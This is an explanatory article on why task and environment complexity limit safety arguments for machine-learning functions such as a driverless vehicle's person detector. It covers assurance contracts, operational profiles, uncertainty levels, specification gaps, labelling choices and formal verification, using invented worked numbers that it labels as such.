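# How task and environment complexity limit safety arguments for machine-learning functions

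## What a safety argument for a machine-learning function has to show

A machine-learning function is a component whose behaviour engineers produce by fitting a model to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Developers build such functions into driver-assistance systems, aircraft, factory robots and medical devices. Where a wrong output can injure someone, regulators and safety engineers want reasons to believe that the function will behave acceptably before anyone depends on it. A safety argument, which many authors call an "assurance argument", sets out those reasons in a structured chain of claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence to support the view that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer submits the argument and its evidence for review as a safety case.

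Engineers have long made safety arguments for conventional electronics and software, but some of the assumptions behind those arguments do not hold for learned components. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists three differences: training data replace a detailed specification of safe behaviour, the trained model's results are uncertain, and engineers often cannot explain how the model reached them. Specialists still disagree about whether a convincing safety argument is possible for the more ambitious functions, such as camera-based obstacle detection in automated vehicles.

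The example used throughout is a person detector, a neural network that receives images from a camera on a small driverless vehicle and marks where people are so that the vehicle can brake. The same network is used, unchanged, in three places. In a fenced warehouse aisle, only trained staff in reflective vests come in, the lighting stays constant and the vehicle moves at walking pace. On a fixed shuttle route, the vehicle drives a few kilometres of road that its operator has surveyed but that the public also uses. In open city traffic, it can drive on any street. The example and its numbers below are invented.

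### Claim, reasoning, assumption, evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. For the aisle, a claim might be that the detector reports every person within eight metres early enough for the vehicle to stop. Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, such as test results, a design analysis or field records. Reasoning connects the two, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones until each has evidence that supports it directly. An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but does not establish, for instance that nobody enters the aisle without a vest. Engineers often diagram the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows for claims, strategies, context and evidence.

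Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, put together a typical argument of this kind for functions that learn from labelled examples. At the top stands the claim that the function meets its safety requirements, given stated assumptions about the operating environment and about the rest of the system (the quality of the sensor readings, say). One of their sample requirements is to locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, with a limit on how often the function may miss that tolerance. Five claims support the top one:

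- The safety requirements on the model are complete and consistent.
- The training and test data are sufficient.
- The chosen type of model and its design are capable of meeting the requirements.
- The measured performance of the trained model does meet them.
- Technical and procedural measures deal with weaknesses that emerge in operation.

Broken hardware and ordinary software bugs fall outside this structure and need an argument of their own.

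A reviewer can accept every test result and still reject the conclusion that the vehicle is safe. Burton and Herd use a scheme from earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues to identify where such an argument is weak. The context may be wrong, as when the argument assumes that everyone on a fenced site wears a vest, but visitors without vests walk in through a gap. The evidence may be poor, for example because the test images were recorded with a better camera than the vehicle's. Or the conclusion may not follow from the evidence, as when the detector reports people reliably but too late for the vehicle to brake. Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid. It is separate from how dangerous the vehicle is, because nobody may be able to show that a very safe vehicle is safe, and a dangerous vehicle may come with a tidy argument.

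### The contract and its probabilistic form

Burton and Herd write the top claim as a contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A safety argument has to show that, for every input i in the set of possible inputs I, if i satisfies the assumptions A, then the model's output M(i) satisfies the guarantees G. The assumptions include the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the warehouse vehicle, the ODD would include the fence, the lamps, the vests and the speed.

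The guarantees must be specified in detail. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is inadequate until someone has settled which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the function must detect one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. A camera delivers many images a second, so one missed frame between two good ones is usually harmless, but a run of misses can lead to a collision. A sample requirement in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023) therefore covers sequences of images. It requires the function to correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate and a position error good enough to avoid collisions. An input i is thus best treated as a whole encounter, a second or two of video.

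No realistic detector fulfils the contract for every encounter. Nor does safety require it, since people accept some residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) from every machine. The probabilistic form therefore asks how often the contract holds:

[ sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold ] ÷ [ sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds ] ≥ AC

P is the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input or situation in actual use. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the function meets its guarantees. The probability of failure, weighted by P and counted only where the assumptions hold, must therefore not exceed 1 − AC.

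The probability of failure depends heavily on P, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the detector misses one fully visible person in 10,000 and one half-hidden person in 50, and the acceptance criterion allows one failure in 1,000 encounters. In the aisle, where there is little to stand behind, half-hidden people make up one encounter in 1,000. The overall failure probability is then about 1.2 in 10,000, and the detector passes. In the city, parked cars often hide people. If one encounter in ten there involves a half-hidden person, the same network fails in about 21 encounters out of 10,000, which is roughly seventeen times as often as in the aisle and twice what the criterion allows. If the true share is one in a hundred, the figure drops to 3 in 10,000 and the detector passes. Somebody has to measure how often people in the city are half-hidden to know which result applies, because studying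 the network can't reveal it.

The same goes for most of the other symbols:

| Term | Meaning | What determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | All inputs the function could receive | The world, as the camera captures it |
| A | Assumptions, including the ODD | The world, and the operator's choice of where to run the vehicle |
| P | Operational profile | The world |
| G | Guarantees on the output | Where people really are, how fast the vehicle stops, and what its designers regard as safe |
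| AC | Acceptance criterion | What society and its regulators will tolerate |
| M | The trained function | Training data, architecture and training procedure |

Only M describes the network. Machine-learning engineers work mainly on improving M, which helps, but even a perfect description of M would not be enough to determine whether the inequality holds.

Because the assumptions are in the denominator, an operator can improve the fraction by narrowing A, without changing the network. For example, if the operator forbids driving in rain, failures in rain no longer count. The safety argument must then also show that the vehicle stays out of the rain. Burton therefore asks for additional arguments that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation. The contract gives no protection outside A.

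He also grants that nobody can characterise P perfectly for something as complex as automated driving. In practice, engineers instead use a failure rate from a finite set of test samples, which introduces statistical problems. Burton and Herd locate the formula's assurance uncertainty in the gap between that estimate and the true failure rate in operation.

### Failure without a fault

In the calculation above, the vehicle failed to detect a person even though the camera worked and the software ran as written. Traditional functional safety, which ISO 26262 covers for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as a dead sensor, a short circuit or a programming error. A second automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when every part works as built. Most of what can go wrong with a learned function falls under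 ISO 21448.

In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance in the environment that exposes a weakness of the function and can lead to harm. Low sun behind a pedestrian is a plausible example for a camera. The weakness can be a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency. A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in the statement of what the function must do. If the requirement for the warehouse detector covers only "standing or walking persons", the detector may meet the requirement and the vehicle may still run over a technician lying on the floor to repair a conveyor. A performance insufficiency is a failure of the trained function to meet its specification, for example when the requirement does cover people lying down but the network misses the technician.

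From the accident report alone the two can look identical. They call for different remedies, though, and more training images will not by themselves repair a requirement that leaves somebody out. Machine learning blurs the line further, because the training set acts as an unwritten specification alongside the written one. Burton, in his 2023 talk, describes a paradox here. Developers turn to machine learning precisely for behaviour that they cannot specify, and then they need a specification to say under which conditions the result is safe. (Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, discuss the underlying mismatch between intention and specification as the "semantic gap".)

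Under ISO 21448, engineers search for triggering conditions, handle those they find by redesign or by restricting use, and then argue that any conditions still unknown are unlikely enough to cause harm. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard doesn't explain how to set a quantitative criterion for when few enough unknown conditions remain. They add that some will inevitably remain in complex systems. They consider combinations of environmental and system states close to unpredictable, unlike obvious conditions such as poor light. An engineer could perhaps go through the combinations that matter in the fenced aisle in an afternoon, but could never finish doing so for a city street.

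### Why task and environment come first

The question "can machine learning be demonstrably safe?" may be too broad to answer. In their position paper *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, Burton and Herd (2023) maintain that the ability to argue that a learned function is safe depends on the complexity of its task and environment, the training and test data, and the complexity of the model. They suggest treating each of these as a continuum and asking what level of safety one can show for a particular function at a particular point on these continuums.

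Burton's talk gives examples ranging from easy to hard. At the easy end is linear regression used as a "virtual sensor", a formula that calculates one quantity in a control system from others. Next are support vector machines, an older and more compact kind of learned model, used to predict trajectories. At the hard end are deep neural networks for predicting pedestrians. He presents this ordering on a slide for discussion, not as a measurement. The models get bigger as the tasks get harder, so the ordering cannot show which of the two weakens the argument. Moving one detector between three places at least keeps the model constant.

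There are two reasons to start with the task and environment. First, most of the contract's terms describe the world. Second, the data and model depend on the task. A test set is a sample of some environment, and nobody can call it representative without saying what it represents. Burton and Herd argue that a model performs at its best only when its capacity matches the difficulty of the task. A simple model on a hard task ignores relations that matter, while a very large model on an easy task fits noise. An operator who insists on city traffic has therefore more or less committed to a large network, which is hard to explain.

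Existing driverless systems support the same conclusion. Burton and McDermid observe that systems one might call fully autonomous already exist in rail and in factories, where the environment is relatively controlled, and they see a spectrum from these settings to more open ones. This evidence is only suggestive, since such systems also differ from city cars in many other ways.

The model still matters. Even in a fenced aisle, a deep network is hard to interpret, and small changes in an image can flip its output. Burton and Herd regard a 2021 safety argument by Burton and colleagues as convincing and comprehensive. It concerned a simple function and a simple learning technique, and the engineers could determine the relevant properties of both the environment and the model with high certainty. A small model would be easier to defend than a large one in the same aisle. But using a small model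 seems unlikely to make the argument for the city convincing, because the operational profile there would be just as hard to know.

### Grading a task and its surroundings

"Complex" is a vague word, and it helps to have something finer. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, offer a framework for classifying AI systems on eight dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Four of the eight concern a system's internal design and its independence from human control. The other four describe what surrounds the system and what it has to do. Environmental diversity covers the types of element present and the interactions between them. Environmental dynamism covers how often, how fast and how much the surroundings change. Breadth is the range of different tasks, and depth is the number and difficulty of the steps that a task involves. In condensed wording, the levels are:

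| Level | Diversity | Dynamism (frequency, speed and magnitude of change) | Breadth | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The system is alone | No change, or negligible change | One task type | One routine step |
| 1 | Few element types, negligible interactions | All three low | Variants of one task type | A few routine steps |
| 2 | Few types, few interactions | One or two medium, the rest low | A few task types | A few complex steps, or many routine ones |
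| 3 | Many types with few interactions, or few types with many | All three medium | Variants of a few task types | Many steps, some of them complex |
| 4 | Many types, many interactions | One high, the others low or medium | Many task types | Many steps, mostly complex |
| 5 | Unbounded types, unbounded interactions | Two or three high | Variants of many task types | Many very complex steps |

"Few" typically means fewer than five. Elements include objects, other agents (human or artificial), physical conditions, and norms and rules. A system can also qualify for a breadth level through the kinds of output it generates or the decision criteria it must satisfy. Whether two things count as one type or two depends on the context. In a hospital, doctors and patients would probably be separate types. For a robot that assists people at home, dressing and feeding are different tasks, but different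 ways of raising an arm are variants of the same task.

The person detector works in an aisle with a vehicle, racks, pallets and staff. There are few interactions among them, and changes are slow and small, so diversity 2 and dynamism 1 look right. City traffic gets 5 on both because nobody can bound the types of thing on a street or the ways they affect one another, and the scene changes often and fast. The shuttle route is harder to rate. Its many types of element and many interactions would put it at diversity 4, with dynamism around 3, but the public can bring anything onto a public road, so someone could reasonably argue for diversity 5. Where two neighbouring levels both seem to fit, Porter and colleagues suggest taking the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk.

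Nearly all the difference between the three settings comes from the environment, since the detector performs a single task in all of them. Its breadth is 0 in the aisle and perhaps 1 in the city, where "person" includes toddlers, wheelchair users and people on scooters. Its depth might rise from 1 to 2 as the images become more cluttered. A whole automated vehicle, which also has to plan routes and negotiate junctions, would score much higher on both.

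These grades are ranks, so a step from 2 to 3 need not equal a step from 4 to 5. Porter and colleagues had sixteen researchers and practitioners try the framework and asked them whether it was usable and useful. Some found levels 2 and 3 hard to tell apart on certain dimensions. The exercise did not examine whether a higher level goes with a weaker safety argument, so that link still rests on reasoning. The framework also defines the environment as only what the system can perceive or detect. Things that a camera cannot pick up, such as a child behind a van, may matter more to a safety argument than anything in view, so it would be prudent to include them in the grading.

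### Four levels of uncertainty

A harder environment produces more uncertainty and also a different kind of uncertainty, and the difference in kind matters more for the safety argument. Burton and Herd distinguish the kinds using a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow.

Level 1 is random variation in the world. For example, when a worker stays on the same spot, the position the detector reports still varies by a few centimetres because of noise in the camera's sensor. Engineers can measure this variance and leave a margin for it.

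Level 2 uncertainty is uncertainty about a probability estimated from limited evidence. Suppose the detector misses 12 people in 10,000 independent test encounters. The best estimate of the miss rate is 12 in 10,000, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to about 21 in 10,000. More tests of the same kind will narrow the interval.

Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete enough to bear on the question. Suppose all 10,000 encounters come from the day shift, but the vehicle also runs at night with half the lamps off. The interval from 6 to 21 is still calculated correctly, but it describes only day shifts. Another 10,000 daytime encounters would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to night operation, whereas a few hundred night encounters might lead to an entirely different conclusion.

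Level 4 is uncertainty about the structure of the problem, including which things exist in the environment, which of their properties matter, and how they relate to each other. In the night-shift case, someone knew that lighting was a variable, but in the city the list of variables is itself uncertain. For example, it may be unclear whether the detector should count a person inside a carnival costume as a pedestrian, or someone carrying a mattress that hides everything but the feet. Engineers can add the cases they think of to the test plan, but there may be others that nobody has thought of, and no confidence interval covers those. Burton and Herd hold that reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible at this level and that only qualitative judgement remains.

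In a high-confidence argument, the assertions carry at most "mild" uncertainty at each of the four levels, where mild means that there is enough information for a precise judgement. It is not obvious how anyone could judge precisely at Level 4, given how that level is described. The most workable reading is probably that the setting has to be arranged so that the structure of the problem is hardly in doubt from the start. A fence helps a good deal with this. Once the aisle is closed off and the staff are trained, the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from noise, sample size and the occasional oversight, such as forgetting the night shift.

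Burton and Herd's analysis of a pedestrian-recognition function supports this reading. They find that an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian can leave severe uncertainty or outright ignorance at Level 4, and they do not list a larger test set among the remedies. One remedy is to change the requirement so that the function detects every obstacle, human or not, which makes the question about the costume irrelevant. Another is to restrict the environment more tightly. They also propose continuing to collect observations in operation to improve knowledge of the input space, but this takes time, and the vehicle needs a safe way to operate in the meantime.

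## Stating what safe behaviour is when the task is open-ended

Someone has to write down the person detector's guarantees before anyone can measure whether it meets them. The operator wants the vehicle not to hit people, but nobody can test a neural network against that goal directly, because the network only turns images into bounding boxes. Engineers therefore refine the goal, step by step, into properties they can measure on images. Each step involves a judgement and can lose part of what the operator meant.

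### From "do not hit people" to a threshold

If the goal is taken literally, only a parked vehicle meets it. A hypothetical case study in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) starts from a more realistic goal, that an automated car should obey the traffic code and cause less net risk than human drivers do in comparable conditions. The word "net" hides a judgement, because a fleet that injured fewer people overall but more children would still compare favourably.

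The next step is a detection distance. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration b, the vehicle needs this distance to stop:

d = v·t + v² ÷ (2b)

With a delay of half a second, some invented but plausible values give:

| Setting | Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse aisle | 5 km/h | 2 m/s² | 1.2 m |
| Shuttle route | 20 km/h | 2 m/s² | 10.5 m |
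| City street, dry | 50 km/h | 6 m/s² | 23 m |
| City street, wet | 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 31 m |

The deceleration is partly a choice, because the shuttle could brake harder but standing passengers would fall. Its designers therefore have to weigh the safety of people inside against that of people outside. Treating the detection distance as the whole requirement loses more of the goal. "Detect every person at 23 metres" leaves out the child who steps from between parked cars 12 metres ahead. A camera cannot see her sooner, and on a dry street the car can stop in 12 metres only if it is travelling at less than about 34 km/h. "Do not hit people" therefore also requires a rule about speed beside parked cars, which an engineer will not write if they refine the goal only into detector requirements.

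The next element is a tolerance on position, such as the 20 centimetres in Burton and Herd's sample requirement. It matters most in the sideways direction, where an error can change whether someone at the kerb is detected as being in the vehicle's path. If the tolerance applies to the middle of the body, the detector can be accurate to the centimetre without showing that a wheelchair's footplates stick out into the lane.

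Then someone has to decide how often the detector may fail. The earlier calculation allowed one failure in 1,000 encounters. Suppose that figure came from a target of at most one person struck in a million encounters, plus an estimate that in 999 of 1,000 detector failures the person steps aside or a bumper switch stops the vehicle in time. The estimate may hold for trained staff beside a vehicle at walking pace. Toddlers don't reliably step aside, and at 50 km/h a bumper switch acts too late, so one failure in 1,000 encounters would be far too many in the city. Engineers have little guidance on this step. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), several aviation guidelines give no examples of how to translate a system's safety objectives into performance requirements for a component, and they do not apply to components that include machine learning.

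Metrics from computer vision are at the bottom. Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Imagine 100 people who each appear in 20 images. One detector misses each person in one image. Another misses five people in all 20 images and always finds the rest. Both have a recall of 95%, but the second is far more likely to let the vehicle run someone over. Si, Krini and colleagues complain more generally that quality criteria in computer vision do not consider safety. A requirement on whole image sequences would distinguish the two detectors, but somebody has to notice that it is needed. Burton and Herd warn that the relevant properties may become apparent only during testing or operation. They also treat it as a hypothesis that measured properties such as recall imply the guarantees at all.

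Robustness means, roughly, that small changes to the input do not change the output. Burton and Herd give as one example robustness to sensor noise with a limit in the L-infinity norm, which means that no single pixel changes by more than a set amount. A tight limit covers faint noise across the whole image but not a raindrop on the lens, which changes a few pixels completely. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* describes another approach, which is to require reliability under image changes that do not impair human vision. This seems sensible, but it leaves out fog, which impairs human vision and in which the vehicle may still have to avoid people.

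Engineers also cannot require that small changes to the input never alter the output. A long enough series of tiny edits can turn a picture of a person into a picture of an empty aisle, so the output has to switch at some point in the series. Where it should switch depends on what counts as a person.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, sketch a more systematic route from the vehicle to the detector. Let S be the set of safe situations. Working backwards through the controller, the part that decides when to brake, engineers find every detector report that would lead the controller to keep the vehicle in S. Computer scientists call the result the weakest precondition, wp(controller)(S). The requirement on the detector is then:

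for every x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

In other words, as long as the situation is safe now, the detector must report something on which the controller will act safely. In the aisle, a report that places a worker half a metre too close would meet this requirement, because the vehicle would only stop early. The method is appealing because it derives the tolerances from what the controller needs. However, it requires a causal model of how the vehicle's actions change the scene, and Rueß and Burton present it as an initial idea that still needs to be tried on real systems. They also note that the two sides of the formula are in different languages, since x is a state of the world and the report is an entry in the vehicle's internal model. Someone still has to decide which things in the world the entry "person" refers to.

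Even a complete set of thresholds needs revision over time. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), an industrial study, lists shifting performance goals among the difficulties developers face, along with keeping safety validation in line with new data and newly recognised risks.

### The semantic gap and its causes

The losses described above are instances of the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend and what they specify. Bergenhem and colleagues (2015) defined the gap in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, connected it with driving tasks that are partly implicit, and recommended more refinement steps. Smaller steps are easier to review, but they won't recover an intention that nobody thought to state.

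Burton and colleagues' *Mind the Gaps* traces the semantic gap to three causes: an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

They consider it impossible to specify the urban driving environment completely, partly because it changes in response to the vehicles. For example, pedestrians who learn that the shuttle always stops may start walking out in front of it, and a specification based on their earlier behaviour would then be inaccurate.

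The system is unpredictable because a learned function gives graded and sometimes erratic answers. In one illustration, a network gives an object in a video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a human and a 67% probability of being a road sign. A rule such as "if there is a person, brake" can't be applied directly to these answers. Someone has to choose the percentage at which the vehicle brakes and decide how much weight to give the previous frame.

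The transfer of decisions is perhaps the easiest cause to overlook. *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* points out that under the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 the driver was responsible for anything outside the defined functions. Omissions in the specification could stay harmless for years because the driver made up for them. Without a driver, somebody has to specify a function for each omission. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, give the example of a driverless regional train, which needs obstacle detection as a new function because no driver is watching the track. Some of what drivers do also conflicts with the written rules. Burton and colleagues mention crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle. A car that does not cross the line obeys the law but may be hit from behind.

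Their other case study, on the treatment of sepsis, shows the same gap between what a system is meant to do and what its developers can specify. AI Clinician is an experimental advisory system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It is intended to treat and cure the patient, but its developers could specify only that it should sort the patient into one of 750 states using 48 recorded variables, then choose the doses likely to lead to a better-scoring state, regardless of the patient's history. Some fluid losses are never recorded electronically, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who, as any clinician at the bedside could see, is already overloaded with it. A doctor makes the final decision, which ought to help, but Burton and colleagues expect that busy doctors may come to follow the advice without questioning it.

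### What counts as a pedestrian

Most people can easily recognise a pedestrian but would struggle to write down how they do it. Burton and Herd call "pedestrian" an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of an image, because an image is a set of pixel values and the concept exists only at another level. Developers therefore define the word by example. Annotators draw boxes around the people in many thousands of images, and the network learns to reproduce the boxes. For this reason, Burton and Herd treat the selected dataset as an implicit specification. Where the written requirement and the labels disagree, the network learns to match the labels.

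This means that annotators, or whoever writes their instructions, make safety decisions. They decide whether the box around a wheelchair user includes the chair, and whether the box around somebody visible only from the waist up covers the visible half or the estimated whole. If the vehicle judges distance by the height of the box, a box around the visible half makes the person look about twice as far away as they are. A reflection in a shop window is not a person at that spot, so it presumably gets no label. But a human driver who sees in the glass that someone is about to come round the corner will slow down, and those labels do not train a network to treat the reflection as a warning.

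A labelling rule meant to save annotators time can also set a safety limit. Suppose the rule is to skip anyone less than 40 pixels tall. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, an adult of 1.7 metres is 40 pixels tall at 42.5 metres, but a child of one metre is 40 pixels tall at 25 metres. On a wet street at 50 km/h, the car needs 31 metres to stop. The dataset now specifies that the car may overlook small children at the distance where it has to start braking, although nobody decided this. The test results won't reveal the problem if annotators labelled the test images under the same rule, because failing to detect an unlabelled child doesn't count as a miss.

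Training data can also impose conditions that no one specified. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from ISO 21448 in which a detection algorithm ignores a person on a skateboard because they move faster than the pedestrians in the training data. No requirement limited pedestrians to walking speed. The example is an illustration, not an accident report, but the mechanism is plausible.

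Labels are also sometimes wrong. Burton and Herd caution that manual labelling can have a high error rate and that errors may be more common for certain kinds of input. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether the detector or the annotator made the mistake. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser scanners, shows a detection counted as wrong in a scene from KITTI, a public driving dataset. According to the paper, there may have been a real object there that nobody had annotated.

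### Listing the operating conditions

Engineers do at least have a common vocabulary for the surroundings. ISO 34503 sorts the conditions in an ODD into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). ASAM OpenODD, from an industry body that standardises development tools, aims to provide a machine-readable format for the same kind of description. With these, engineers can define "light rain" as a rainfall rate, so that the operator, the supplier and the regulator all mean the same thing by it.

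Such a description specifies which conditions are permitted, but not how they affect behaviour. If the shuttle's ODD permits rain up to a certain rate, the entry doesn't specify how much that rain shortens the detection range, how much longer the shuttle takes to stop, or whether it should slow down. Nolte and colleagues separate the ODD from the behaviour specification and the list of abilities the vehicle needs, and note that work on either the ODD or the behaviour can force changes in the other. In their approach, the ODD also sets requirements for the labels, because the dataset's classes must include the types of object the vehicle has to respond to.

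*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes attaching the conditions to each performance requirement. "Find 99% of people at 25 metres" would become "find 99% of people at 25 metres in rain up to this rate and with sensor noise up to that level". An assessor can then test the detector separately under each set of conditions, which matters because a setting that works in one condition may not work in another. In the laser-scanner study, the vehicle discards a detection when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold removes more wrong detections but also more correct ones, which leaves real cars out of the motion planner's input. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* includes scenes where a threshold chosen under different conditions accepts a wrong detection that a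 threshold chosen for the scene's own conditions would have rejected.

### Asking for any obstacle instead

Engineers could avoid the difficulty of defining "pedestrian" by requiring the vehicle to stop for any obstacle. The vehicle would then have to report anything taller than, say, ten centimetres in the space it is about to enter, which is a largely geometric requirement. It would no longer matter whether the annotators had considered people in costumes or wheelchairs, and a laser scanner can detect that a space is occupied without identifying the object.

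*Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) summarises the official investigation of an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dual carriageway. The system had detected her but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its prediction of her path and started another, even though the car needed to avoid her whichever class she was assigned.

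The same accident also shows that false alarms are a drawback of the remedy. The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was unavoidable. The situation called for braking, but the designers had made the system suppress it in such cases because they wanted to avoid braking for false alarms and assumed that the safety driver would step in. She was looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the most probable cause, with poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors, so the crash was not only a problem of definition.

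A detector of "any obstacle" would probably raise more false alarms. Steam from a drain can look solid to a laser scanner, and a plastic bag takes up space. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that cause spurious radar reflections, and note that wrongful emergency braking can itself do severe harm. If the shuttle meets one such false obstacle per kilometre at 20 km/h, it brakes hard unnecessarily twenty times an hour. The engineers will then want to exempt steam and litter, and "obstacle" will come to mean "something that it would be harmful to hit", which is again a matter of meaning. A size limit doesn't solve the problem, because a blown-up carrier bag can be larger than the visible arm of someone lying behind a kerb.

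Without object classes, it is also harder to predict which objects might move. A lamp post and a child at the kerb are both stationary obstacles outside the vehicle's path, but only the child may run into the road. A vehicle that doesn't distinguish between them must either pass both very slowly or risk hitting the child. Tracking each object's movement regardless of its class would have helped in Tempe, but it can't be used to predict that a child who is standing still may run out.

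The remedy therefore works best where needless stops do little harm. In the aisle, the vehicle is slow, nobody follows close behind and there are few people whose movements it must predict, so "stop for anything" is a good requirement, perhaps with an exception for the plastic strips in a doorway. In the city, the same requirement could serve as a last check at close range, but the vehicle would still need to recognise pedestrians.

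### Whether learning or the open road is to blame

Specialists disagree about how much of this difficulty comes from machine learning. Nolte and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of the open context is the root cause of the assurance problems that affect automated driving in general, however engineers build the vehicle. They are responding to a slogan by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". In their view, machine learning is only one of the things that break the Vee, the traditional V-shaped development process in which engineers refine requirements down one side and test against each of them on the way back up.

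To specify which situations a vehicle must handle, engineers have to understand the world it drives in, whether its software is handwritten or a neural network. Researchers also have not yet settled how to measure the safety of the whole vehicle and break the result down into pass-or-fail tests. ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification on safety and AI, takes the requirements on the vehicle as given before its own process starts, so any gaps in them carry over into that process.

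Their case study illustrates this with a pedestrian hidden between parked cars. The dangerous behaviour is staying in lane at a speed too high for the car to stop in time. The cause is a specification insufficiency, the omission of hidden areas that may contain people. The triggering condition is a person in such an area. Nolte and colleagues repair the specification by adding hidden areas to the vehicle's model of the world and "responding to occluded vulnerable road users" to its required abilities. The analysis up to this point would be identical for a car with no learned parts. They turn to machine learning only in the last step, which requires the training dataset to contain labelled hidden areas.

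They do grant that some difficulties are specific to AI. These include the opacity and sensitivity of large networks, as well as questions about dataset labels and coverage that arise only for functions that learn from data. *Mind the Gaps*, by Burton and colleagues, gives more weight to what learning adds. It describes a "no free lunch" effect, in which the effort developers save on the specification is needed later to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a middle position in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They hold that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes but that engineers must supplement them, especially where learned functions handle perception and decisions.

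One way to judge the dispute is to ask which errors would remain if handwritten rules replaced the learned function. The error with the hidden child would remain, because a programmer who never thought of hidden areas would make the car drive past the parked vehicles just as fast. Nolte and colleagues therefore seem to be right about this case. The skateboarder case is less clear. A programmer could also make the mistake of discarding any "pedestrian" who moves faster than a brisk walk, but a reviewer could read that threshold in the code and object to it. In a trained network, the same threshold is spread over millions of parameters, and the developers may not know it is there until a test or an accident reveals it. Learning from data need not produce a worse specification than a programmer would, but it makes it harder to find out what has been specified.

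The case study itself has this difficulty at its last step. A dataset with labelled hidden areas meets the stated requirement, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained network recognises such areas on a new street, or that the car slows down for them. A reviewer could trace the requirement through handwritten rules into the code, but can trace it only as far as the dataset when the function is a trained network, so the rest has to be checked by testing.

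So far the disagreement rests on argument and examples. Nolte and colleagues call their work a position paper and their case hypothetical, and *Mind the Gaps* does not compare a learned function with a handwritten one for the same task. The cause still matters to the warehouse operator, because a fence would nearly close the semantic gap if the open environment were the only cause, but it would not make a network's answers less erratic.

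## What can be proved about a network, from small input spaces to camera images

Engineers can use formal verification to try to prove mathematically that none of a network's erratic answers is dangerous, instead of relying on samples. They specify a region of inputs and a condition the outputs must meet, and a program called a solver, or verifier, searches the region for an input whose output breaks the condition. The program finds such an input (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

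The question has the form of Burton and Herd's contract, but the assumptions and guarantees must be formulas over the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Where engineers can write such formulas, a proof covers every input in the region, however rare, which no number of tests can do. The engineers therefore don't need to know the operational profile inside that region.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

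Most of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two such units that compares two readings of the same distance, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the size of the disagreement. Suppose the engineers want a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

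The method that takes the least computation calculates an interval for each unit's output from the intervals of its inputs. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails, even though the property is true. The method doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be large at once.

Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that fact. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Both cases stay under 1.5, which completes the proof. If the engineers had asked for y ≤ 0.8, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

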